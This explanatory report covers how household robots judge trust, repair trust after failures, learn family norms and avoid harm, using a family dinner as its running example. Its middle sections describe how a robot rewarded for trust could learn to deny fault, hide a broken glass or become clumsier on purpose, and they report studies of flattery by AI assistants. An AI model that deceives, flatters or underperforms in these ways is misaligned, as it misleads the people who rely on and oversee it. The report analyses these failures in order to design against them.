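The second row shows how slowly the robot's trust changes. The robot trusts a partner as long as it remembers at least as many good episodes as bad ones. It began with four good episodes and added 50 more, so it still trusted the partner after 50 failures in a row. It would have stopped only after the 55th. At one dinner a night, a brother who had behaved well for seven weeks could then lie every evening for nearly eight weeks before the robot stopped trusting him.

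The robot would adapt faster if it gave older episodes less weight. If it multiplied the weight of every earlier episode by 0.9 each round, for example, it would stop trusting the same partner after seven failures. But a habitual liar could also regain the robot's trust with about seven honest answers, perhaps just before telling a lie that mattered. *Learning to Trust* (2025) presents a Bayesian method for the wider problem of adapting to advisers whose reliability varies.

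The simulation also made distrust look better than it is, because it didn't penalize the robot for checking the partner's work or taking over. A robot that permanently distrusted everyone would probably have had the best results. When the researchers made the robot initially distrust the partner who was right 80% of the time, success rose slightly, to 81%, and the prejudice faded with experience. In a family, though, a five-year-old who is laying out the forks may stop helping if the robot corrects every one.

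### Other ways to calculate trust

Many other methods are available. For a 2026 review, Vinanzi and colleagues searched for computational models of trust published from 2013 to 2023 and narrowed 1,916 records to 101 studies that tested a model, about half of them only in simulation. The table groups these studies by method and gives an example of how each method could apply to the brother.

| Method | Studies | How a robot might judge the brother |
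|---|---|---|
| Deterministic only | 54 | Put his past accuracy and other measurements into a fixed formula |
| Probabilistic only | 28 | Update the probability that he is reliable after each answer |
| Machine learning only | 8 | Learn from experience when following his advice leads to good results |
| Game theory only | 2 | Compare what he and the robot would each gain if he lied |
| More than one method | 9 | Use a learned model to estimate the probabilities, for example |

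A deterministic model always gives the same result for the same inputs. Of the 57 studies that used one, alone or with another method, 35 used a linear combination, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a builder defines trust as 0.6 times a person's past accuracy plus 0.4 times their attention to the table. The brother is right half the time but always attentive, so he scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. The grandfather is right 80% of the time but attentive 40% of the time, so he scores 0.64. The brother scores higher because the formula counts attention as a sign of reliability, even though he needs to pay attention to choose a good moment to lie. The builder can see this fault and correct it, which would be harder with a neural network.

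Forty of the 101 studies dealt with robots that trust people, and 17 used the person's task performance as an input. This works well for dividing up tasks. In an example from the review, a robot learns that someone often drops dishes, so it offers to carry them and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery, trusting the person with one task but not the other. It would need to make the same kind of distinction to believe the grandfather about the family's habits but not about what is on a plate across the table.

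Performance is weak evidence of honesty, though, and a robot that keeps a score for each member of the family is also monitoring them. Vinanzi and colleagues recommend that people know about the monitoring and be able to challenge the result. If the brother asks why the robot no longer believes him, it should be able to reply, "You've told me three times that she'd finished, and she hadn't." He can then point out that on one of those evenings she had finished and then asked for a second helping.

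### Estimating how far people trust the robot

The robot also needs to know how far the family relies on it. If the mother thinks the robot can judge whether her daughter has finished eating, she may stop watching the plates, and then nobody will catch its mistakes. Questionnaires can measure trust after a task, but they miss changes during the task, and people won't fill them in at dinner. The robot therefore has to infer trust from what people do.

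Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, did this with a robot arm that helped people mix chemicals. They tracked how much each person looked at the robot's gripper and at the task, how far their head moved from its starting position, how closely the speed of their hand matched the robot's, and how long they took to respond to its movements. To compare speeds, they placed each on a scale from the slowest to the fastest observed:

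speed match = 1 − |human speed − robot speed|

If a person's hand is moving at 0.6 on its scale and the gripper at 0.9 on its own scale, the match is 0.7. The researchers scored reaction time by dividing the delay between the robot's start and the person's by the duration of the robot's movement, so a person who starts half a second into a two-second movement scores 0.25. The researchers also measured how smooth and how curved the robot's path was.

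People find it hard to say exactly how much they trust a robot arm, so the researchers had them compare two movements at a time and choose the one they trusted more. The movements differed in how long they took, how far the robot stayed from the person's body and how high it raised the gripper. The best machine-learning model used the differences in these measurements to predict people's choices with 84.07% accuracy. It can therefore help a robot choose between two movements, but it can't determine whether the person trusts either one.

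People's behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of whether they trust a robot. Campagna and colleagues cite research in which people who lacked confidence in a robot moved about more, and other research in which they froze until it had finished. Someone who keeps watching the gripper may distrust the robot, or may just be careful because the soup is hot. What people let the robot do seems to be more direct evidence. If the mother leaves the room while it is serving, she probably trusts it, unless she had to leave because the baby started crying.

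### When people trust a robot too much

People can over-trust a robot, relying on it for more than it can do, or under-trust it and not use abilities it has. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) aim for "justified trust", in which the robot's abilities meet people's expectations and it tells them enough to understand its behaviour. They warn that a robot's social skills can produce blind trust if it isn't also transparent, because people readily attribute thoughts, intentions and emotions to robots.

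An experiment with a robot called Navel shows how a friendly manner can have this effect. In *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026), 40 people discussed personal concerns with Navel over three rounds, using a deck of divination cards. For half of them, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly, used their names and recalled earlier topics. For the other half, it had a neutral face, spoke in a detached way and had no such memory. Its interpretations of the cards had the same content in both conditions.

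The researchers measured cognitive trust, the belief that the robot is competent and reliable, separately from affective trust, the belief that it cares. Cognitive trust formed early, while affective trust grew over the rounds. The warm manner increased both and made people more certain of their judgements. Some of the extra cognitive trust may have been justified, because remembering a conversation is a real ability. But a warm voice doesn't make a robot better at interpreting a card or telling whether a child has finished her pasta.

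Children may trust a robot about as readily as a person, even when they don't think the robot has much of a mind. In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues had 94 Italian children aged three to nine play a guessing game with a NAO robot or an adult. A doll was hidden under one of two boxes, and the partner always guessed first. The researchers arranged the guesses so that the partner earned the child's trust, lost it, then had a chance to regain it. They counted a child as trusting the partner once the child copied three guesses in a row.

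Overall, children trusted the robot and the adult about equally, although they attributed far fewer mental states to the robot. Three-year-olds tended to trust the adult more, while seven-year-olds tended to trust the robot more. Neither the robot nor the adult had seen where the doll went, so as far as the children could tell, any success was luck. A child could come to trust a robot in the same way after it guessed correctly at a few dinners, and might then believe it about something dangerous.

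### What a robot says after a failure

A failure can correct over-trust, or it can destroy trust that the robot deserves. What the robot says afterwards influences which of these happens. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested four kinds of message in an online game set in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, players either sent a robot to deliver medicine on its own or steered it themselves, and also did a counting task. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked alone. After a failure, it gave one of these messages:

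- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a staff member had since cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that it wouldn't happen again
- a denial, such as that it had made no mistake because the room information it received was wrong

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the data from 16 players. They assumed that a person is in one of two unobserved states, high or low trust, and estimated the probability of moving between them. Players in the high-trust state sent the robot on every delivery to a single room and on 91% of deliveries to several rooms. In the low-trust state, they sent it about half the time. The model's estimates of trust rose with the players' own ratings.

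| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and gave a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| It failed and gave a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| It failed, apologised and promised | 67% | 4% |
| It failed and denied responsibility | 88% | 0% |

Long explanations were thus the best way to restore low trust, and denial was the best way to keep people from losing trust. With so few players, small differences, such as that between 88% and 83%, may be due to chance. The long explanations also described a repair, so the repair rather than the length may have reassured people. Because the robot always gave a message after failing, the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than silence.

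The game's scoring gives a reason to doubt that restoring trust was good for the players. They earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot was worth an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

This is less than half of what they earned by steering. Sending the robot would have been the better choice only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. On points alone, players in the low-trust state were closer to the right decision, and a message that restored their trust would have lowered their scores. The review by Vinanzi and colleagues mentions a similar result from 2020, in which increasing people's trust could reduce a team's performance when the robot made mistakes.

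### Why a robot should not maximise trust

Suppose a builder rewards a robot for keeping people's trust high. If the robot picks one of the four messages at random after a failure, a person in the high-trust state has a 78% chance of staying there. Denial has an advantage of +10 percentage points over that average, and an apology has an advantage of −11. The learning rule from the start of this report would therefore make the robot deny responsibility more often and apologise less. The robot wouldn't need any concept of lying to learn this, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the denial is true.

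Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault, but they see no ethical problem with truthful denials. If the father told the robot to put a plastic bowl in the oven, it can fairly say that it followed his instruction. A builder could keep the robot's denials truthful by letting it use only messages that its records support.

A robot rewarded for trust could mislead people in ways other than denial. It could hide a broken glass, since a failure nobody notices doesn't lower trust, or take only the easiest jobs. Like flattery, these tactics improve people's opinion of the robot without improving its work. The robot could also misuse long explanations, for example by blaming a smudged lens after every failure and assuring the family each time that someone had cleaned it. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language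 models can be convincing but wrong, or fail to reflect how the system reached its decision.

The builder should aim for calibrated trust, which matches the robot's ability. This requires separate estimates for different tasks, because one overall level of trust can be too high and too low at once. Suppose the mother thinks the robot succeeds at everything 90% of the time:

| Task | Robot's actual success rate | Mother's estimate | What the robot should tell her |
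|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying bowls | 99% | 90% | She can leave this to the robot |
| Carrying wine glasses | 80% | 90% | It breaks more than she thinks |
| Judging whether a child has finished | 60% | 90% | She should check before it takes a plate |

One way to reward calibration is to penalise the squared difference between the person's estimate, *q*, and the robot's actual success rate, *p*:

penalty = (*q* − *p*)²

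For wine glasses, the penalty starts at (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. If the robot breaks one and denies it, the mother's estimate stays at 90% and the penalty stays at 0.01. If it admits the mistake and her estimate falls to 82%, the penalty drops to 0.0004. Admitting the mistake now gives the robot a higher reward than denying it, even though it lowers her trust.

This reward also has a loophole. If the mother's estimate is too low, the robot can reduce the penalty by becoming clumsier until its performance matches her estimate. The builder therefore has to reward good work separately, and heavily enough to remove this incentive. The success rates should also come from a record that the robot can't alter, and the family should judge whether each job went well.

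The robot's estimate of the mother's trust will be uncertain, since it can observe only her behaviour. It could ask her, "How often do you think I'm right about whether she's finished?" If she says nine times out of ten, it can tell her that the real figure is six and ask her to check. A robot trained only to maximise trust would have no reason to raise the subject.

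## Teaching norms, and telling them from mere approval

Even a robot that knows whom to believe can misunderstand a correction. Suppose the dinner robot reaches for a mug and the mother says, "Leave it, that's Grandpa's." She might mean that he hasn't finished his tea, that she would like the robot to start with the plates, or that nobody else in the family touches his mug. If the robot records only that she disapproved, it won't know whether to take the mug tomorrow. The last of these would be a social norm, a standard of conduct that members of a community follow, expect of one another and enforce.

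### What a robot must store to hold a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm by five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

| Part | Meaning | The grandfather's mug |
|---|---|---|
| S | The community | This family |
| C | The context | Clearing up at home |
| A | The action | Picking up the mug |
| D_f | How strongly people require or forbid the action | −0.6, a fairly strong prohibition |
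| P | How far people actually comply | Nearly always |

The force, D_f, can run from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for something people merely permit, to +1 for the strictest requirement.

A norm differs from a habit because people demand it of one another. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't insist that others do. In a coffee shop, by contrast, people both queue and expect everyone else to queue. A robot can look for this difference in how family members treat each other, as in this invented example:

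| Behaviour | Who does it | Who objects if someone doesn't | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking milk in coffee | 4 of 5 | Nobody | A common preference |
| Not whistling at the table | 2 of 5 | The mother | One person's preference |
| Leaving the blue mug to the grandfather | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A norm |

A simple reward can't show the difference, because the mother gives the robot −1 both for whistling and for taking the mug.

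People expect more of each other than a list of norms. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into five components:

- a system of norms
- a vocabulary for talking about them
- the ability to detect and judge violations, perhaps with some emotional response
- the ability to let norms guide decisions and actions
- the ability to communicate about violations, for example by criticising, explaining or apologising

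A robot can have some of these without the others. Young children notice many violations but find it hard to fit norms into their own plans. A robot might likewise tell the brother to put the mug down, then pick it up itself while clearing.

Judging a person for violating a norm also requires evidence about whether they meant to. Malle and Scheutz give the example of a woman who leaves a shop in a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. About 75% of people judge this to be intentional. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt supports that judgement, while learning that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room undermines it. Before blaming the brother, the robot should find out whether he mistook the mug for his own.

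This framework describes what ordinary people expect, and Malle and Scheutz don't claim that it defines true moral competence. They suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and at least one of the other components, so a robot could meet that standard without actually having them.

### Teaching norms through a game

Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose that builders first ask members of the community which norms apply where the robot will work, and use the answers as a starting set. A program without a body then plays a "Norm Learning Game", in which it receives a description of a situation and proposes what to do, and people from the community correct it. Later rounds take place in virtual reality. The physical robot starts work only once these tests show that it follows the norms reliably.

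Suppose the program proposes to clear every cup from the table. A player could correct its idea of the context by saying that people are still having breakfast. They could also add a missing norm, such as leaving the grandfather's mug where it is. If the program already has that norm, they could correct its strength by saying that leaving the mug alone matters more than finishing quickly.

To find out what a starting set of norms might contain, the researchers showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach. People had up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common requirements and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 requirements, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot therefore needs to recognise where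 it is before it can choose the right norms.

Another 100 people judged whether norms on a ready-made list applied to a place. More than 90% recognised the requirements that belonged there, but about half also accepted requirements taken from other places. People agreed with about 80% of the prohibitions that belonged and 70% of those that didn't. A builder who only asked a family to approve a list would probably end up with norms that nobody in the family would have mentioned.

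Prohibitions are also hard to learn by watching. If nobody touches the grandfather's mug, the robot never sees anyone object. In the game, it can propose taking the mug and find out without upsetting him.

To choose between norms, the robot adds up the penalties for breaking them. It gets no reward for obeying, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for not doing forbidden things. Malle and colleagues treat efficiency as a norm too, with a force of perhaps 0.3. If leaving the mug slows the robot down, the penalty is 0.3. The penalty for picking it up is 0.6, so the robot leaves it. If the mug is about to tip hot tea over the child, and preventing that has a force of 0.9, the robot should grab it.

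The studies measured people's norms, however, and not a robot's behaviour. Malle and colleagues had yet to test a robot taught in this way.

### Learning who owns the mug

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learned norms, though only about property. Its opening example is a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this, the robot can learn who owns the mug, that it shouldn't pick the mug up, and that the ownership is the reason.

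Their system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of actions that are allowed or forbidden with particular objects, and general rules such as "do not throw away anything that belongs to someone". If it calculates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to a person, it uses the same probability that this rule protects the wallet. It follows the rule if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the user.

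The robot learns rules from examples by starting with a broad rule and adding conditions. Suppose someone stops it from taking the grandfather's blue mug. "Never pick anything up" would explain this, but the robot already knows it may pick up a blue bowl that belongs to nobody. "Never pick up blue things" fails for the same reason. "Never pick up the grandfather's things" fits both examples, so the robot can keep it until another example contradicts it.

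People can also state a rule directly. The system assumes that they may leave out conditions but don't intend a broader rule than the one they state. "Don't touch my stuff" might apply only while the speaker is using it, but it probably doesn't extend to other people's stuff.

Once the robot has a rule, it can use it to infer who owns what. Suppose it may not throw away anything that has an owner. It gives a 30% chance that an old cup belongs to the grandfather and, independently, a 20% chance that it belongs to the mother. The chance that it belongs to at least one of them is

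1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

If someone now stops the robot from throwing the cup away, and no other rule explains why, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the grandfather owns the cup to 0.3 / 0.44 = 68%, and the probability that the mother does to 45%. These add up to more than 100% because they could own it together.

The robot could instead conclude that it needs a new rule, perhaps about cups. Tan and colleagues gave it a rough test for choosing between these responses. If more than 10% of what people have told the robot conflicts with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners.

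The system was tested on 20 simulated blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The table shows how accurately the learned rules predicted what the robot was allowed to do.

| Share of permissions people provided | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Assuming everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. When the robot learned from corrections while throwing the blocks away, it made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned. When it had to collect the blocks, it again averaged 6.3, but the robot that never learned averaged only 8.75. The benefit of learning therefore depended heavily on how much the task conflicted with the norms.

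Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When it tried to throw away a red object, a person said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It then left the other red objects alone, correctly predicting that they belonged to the same person. When a second person asked it to throw away one of the first person's objects, it refused and apologised. But when the second person claimed to be the only owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away.

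At home, the brother could get rid of the grandfather's mug just by saying, "It's mine." The robot needs to weigh such a claim against the information it already has, including how reliable the brother has been. The system also can't represent borrowing, such as the grandfather lending his mug to a guest for one evening.

### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Even a correct rule can lead to the wrong action. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) describe a man who keeps interrupting a discussion until the moderator asks him to stop talking. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. He has followed the letter of her request but missed its spirit, which was to let other people finish. A robot that took the rule about the mug just as literally might refuse to bring the mug to the grandfather when he asked, or might push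 it off the table with a tray because that doesn't count as picking it up.

Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot can't learn the spirit of a norm from behaviour alone. If everyone leaves the blue mug in the cupboard, the family may forbid its use, or people may dislike drinking from it because it's chipped. If the brother uses it and nobody reacts, he may have permission, or nobody may have noticed. The behaviour is the same whichever explanation is true, so a robot that infers people's goals from what they do can't tell an obligation from an action people happen to find rewarding. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had earlier criticised this kind of inference for neglecting what people would have done in other circumstances.

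The explanation matters even if the robot already behaves well, because different explanations lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose guests arrive and the family runs out of cups. If people avoid the mug only because of the chip, the robot should use it now. If they avoid it because it is the grandfather's, the robot should ask him or wash another cup.

Comparing pairs of actions, as in the feedback methods described earlier, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Arnold and Scheutz ask how many comparisons it would take to teach "show her some respect", and point out that people may disagree about which action is better or find both equally bad. They recommend combining learning from data with explicit norms that people can inspect and correct. They support their case with argument and imagined scenes, and report no experiment showing that the combination works.

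### What pre-trained models know about norms

The argument is much stronger against a robot that only watches behaviour than against one built on a pre-trained language model, which has also learned from text in which people explain, dispute and excuse what they do. A robot built on such a model can probably give reasons why someone might care about a chipped mug, and suggest asking the grandfather before lending it.

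Language models can predict well which behaviour people find appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with ratings that 555 Americans had given to 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings. GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of the participants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7%.

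The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while each person gave only their own opinion. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated reading in church at 6.43, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73.

A model that knows a norm may not apply it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary tasks, such as finding a drink at a friend's house, in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, the model could complete the task with or without breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions stated the norm, the models followed it in 63.8%.

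The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help.

| Help the model received | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large collection | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the scene helped almost as much as stating the rule, but supplying general norms hardly helped. The model seems to have already learned the norms but failed to detect that they applied. A household robot might therefore benefit more from routinely checking who owns each object than from a longer list of rules.

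The tasks about respecting belongings are the closest to the mug example. In those tasks, the three models followed the norm in 56% of trials without help and in 100% when given the rule. But they followed the norm and also completed the task in only 59.3% of trials, because they often failed to get the drink.

A family's own norms are harder to learn, since no model can have read about them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn arbitrary local norms, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. The model controlled a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café. For 200 steps, it could watch the others and see a red X whenever anyone broke the hidden norm. It then had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

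The best model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 44.0%, or 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. The human score of 88% used the best performance for each norm, so an average person would probably have scored lower. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

The models learned mainly from their own violations. They learned less when others were penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw others break this rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. A robot that learned like this would have to take the grandfather's mug and upset him to learn not to take it, even after seeing the family scold the brother for doing so.

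Extra training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a much smaller model to choose acceptable actions and judge other people's, which raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%. It still learned almost nothing from other people's behaviour.

Neither test covers the spirit of a norm very well. *NormGym* uses arbitrary norms, which have no purpose to discover, and in *NormAct* the right answer is always to follow the norm. A better test would include cases in which a sensible person would break the norm.

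### Whose norms count

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle says that a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. This works well when the norm concerns a mug in one household. It works less well when the robot serves several communities at once, or when people in one community disagree. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may interpret the same value so differently that they can't agree on what to require of a machine.

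A pre-trained robot also starts with norms it didn't learn from the people around it. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models' predictions with ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting of a given situation. For each situation, the correlation between predicted and real ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary acts such as talking. Asking in the local language helped only modestly.

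When the researchers didn't name a society, the models' answers were closest to their own predictions for the United States in all but one case, where the United States came second. A robot in Algeria or Japan may therefore follow a model's version of American manners unless its builder or owners correct it.

Models may also misjudge how people enforce norms. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models expect observers to punish and intervene more than people actually do. If a guest drank from the grandfather's mug, most families would say nothing and give the grandfather another cup. A robot with the model's expectations might tell the guest off.

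Robots may not be able to copy human norms exactly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged ways of sharing money with a stranger. They rated most splits as less appropriate when a language model chose them on someone's behalf than when a person did. Similarly, a family might let an aunt comment on a child's table manners but resent the same remark from a robot.

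### Whether acceptance can stand in for ethics

A builder might consider the ethical problem solved if a robot learns its community's norms and people accept what it does. One reason is that people who disagree about moral theory often agree about what to do. The father may think that taking the mug violates a property right, while the mother thinks it would hurt an old man's feelings, but both want the robot to leave it alone. The robot doesn't have to settle their disagreement. The builder can also check whether people accept the robot's behaviour, whereas no one has a test for the correct moral theory. This is much of the appeal of Rolf, Crook and Steil's proposal to start from social needs.

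But communities can accept things that are wrong. Suppose the daughter always clears the table while her brothers stay seated, and everyone, including her, takes this for granted. A robot that learned from the family would hand the dirty plates only to her. No one would complain, and the robot would make the arrangement harder to change. Arnold and Scheutz discuss an objection by Coggins and Steinert that robots bound by current norms could lock in oppressive practices. They reply that efforts to change a practice often rely on norms too. The daughter could appeal to the family's own norm of fairness, for example. That helps only if the robot gives her appeal weight even when the rest of the family rejects it.

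A builder could require that everyone affected accept a norm after hearing the reasons for it. This standard is better than simple acceptance, but it assumes that the daughter's view counts as much as her brothers' and that people should be able to ask for reasons. The builder has to defend these ethical commitments on grounds other than acceptance.

Adding up feedback also involves a choice of this kind. Suppose the brother praises the robot ten times for teasing his sister, and she objects twice. If each remark counts as +1 or −1, the total is +8 and the robot will tease her more. If the robot averages each person's remarks first, the two cancel out. Neither method accounts for the fact that she is the one being teased. A builder could let her veto the teasing, but if every objection counted as a veto, one child could stop the robot from ever serving vegetables.

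### Flattery learned from approval

A robot that learns from approval can also earn it by telling people what they want to hear. Suppose the mother asks whether she was too strict about the unfinished pasta. In the comparison formula used earlier, let a reply score 0.5 for being true and 1 for being welcome. If the truth is unwelcome, the flattering reply scores 0.5 more than the honest one, so she will prefer it about 62% of the time. Training on her choices then makes the robot more flattering, although she never asked for flattery and values honesty somewhat.

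In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five AI assistants consistently flattered users in several kinds of task. In the preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

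In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users in early trials had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release.

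Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. If the mother and daughter each asked a flattering robot about the pasta, both might end up angrier with each other and also like the robot more.

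To reduce flattery, OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would add tests for flattery to its release checks. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained models on examples in which a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion of it. This reduced flattery, but it relied on statements with known answers, which most family arguments lack.

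These remedies also concern what a model says, but a robot can flatter through its actions. It could serve the person who praises it most, or tidy only the rooms that the mother checks. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related point that systems built to satisfy individual preferences are likely to ignore or abuse shared norms.

A builder can reduce the danger by having the robot treat approval as evidence about a norm instead of as the goal. The robot should then give less weight to praise from someone who benefits from a violation, and more to an objection from the person the norm protects. It should also consider that person when they aren't there to object. If the grandfather spends a week in hospital, the brother may enjoy drinking from the blue mug, and the rest of the family may not mind. A robot that works for approval would then have good reason to hand him the mug, but one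 that has learned whom the norm protects would give him another, or suggest that he phone his grandfather and ask.

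## Learning about harm without causing it

A robot that serves a guest tea in the grandfather's mug can apologise and learn from the mistake, but it can't safely learn the same way not to give the child the bottle of pills. A robot using reinforcement learning finds out what an action is worth by trying it, so one that knew nothing about poison would have to give the child the pills, perhaps more than once, before it learned to stop. Praise and criticism don't solve this, because the parents would react only after the child had swallowed the pills.

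### What happens when harm has a price

A builder could set a penalty for harm in advance and add it to the robot's other rewards. Suppose the robot serves soup at each of 200 dinners. If it reaches over a child's head, the soup arrives hot and the robot gets a reward of 1 each time. If it walks around the table, the soup arrives lukewarm and the reward is 0.4. Reaching over the child scalds the child once in the 200 dinners, which carries a penalty of 100.

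Short route: 200 × 1 − 100 = 100

Long route: 200 × 0.4 = 80

A robot that maximises total reward takes the short route and scalds the child, because the reward for 100 bowls of hot soup outweighs the penalty for the burn.

A penalty above 120 would reverse the result, but only for accidents this common. If the short route scalded someone once in 2,000 dinners, the penalty would have to exceed 1,200. But if the builder sets it at a million, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on the long route subtracts an average of 10 per dinner. That is far more than the 0.4 the robot earns, so the robot won't deliver the soup by either route.

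Defenders of a single total can fairly reply that families make such trades too when they serve hot soup to people who might spill it. But parents who accept a small risk of a spill haven't agreed that enough convenience would make up for a burn, and the person who gets burned may not be the one who benefits.

The penalty also has no effect on what the robot learns until an accident happens. If the risk is 0.5% per dinner, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 dinners pass without an accident. In that case, the robot will have 100 examples of the short route going well.

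### Limits, priorities and separate scores

The alternatives do not treat harm as just another amount to add. In the table, the long route now has a small risk too, because no way of carrying soup is perfectly safe.

| What the robot does | Task reward | Chance of a scald | Average total, with a scald at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches over the child | 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Walks around the table | 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.39 |
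| Leaves the soup in the kitchen | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A hard constraint limits the risk and lets the robot maximise its task reward within that limit. With a limit of 0.1% per dinner, the robot walks around the table. But a robot that ran a 0.1% risk every evening would have about a 31% chance of scalding someone within a year. The robot also needs a good estimate of each risk, which it can't get by counting its own accidents. Sometimes every useful option exceeds the limit. If the child has already opened the pills, grabbing the bottle might hurt her hand, and a constraint that covers only harm the robot causes would make the robot stand still.

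Under strict priority, the robot compares risks first and uses task reward only to break ties. It would leave the soup in the kitchen, because any difference in risk outranks any amount of usefulness. The best-known priority order is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that a robot following the first law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient.

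They also retell *Runaround*, the 1942 story that introduced the laws. A robot sent to fetch fuel from a pool on Mercury circles it endlessly, because its orders draw it in and the danger drives it back. If the robot had put orders strictly above self-protection, it would have gone straight in. It gets stuck because a casually worded order balances its unusually strong drive for self-protection, so the story is about the hazards of weighing one law against another.

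A builder can also keep separate scores for reward and punishment, each with its own way of learning. The punishment score could react strongly to a single bad example and fade very slowly, while the reward score averages over many dinners. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents*, use a model of emotion with a similar structure. It has separate numbers for hope, fear, relief and frustration, but it also combines them into an overall value:

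value = hope − fear + relief − frustration

A robot with a hope of 5 and a fear of 4 therefore has the same value, +1, as one with a hope of 1 and no fear. The model also calculates arousal, which could still be higher in the first case and make the robot attend more closely. Keeping the punishment score separate protects people only if that score can stop an action by itself, but false alarms will then stop some harmless actions too.

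### Lessons that need no new victim

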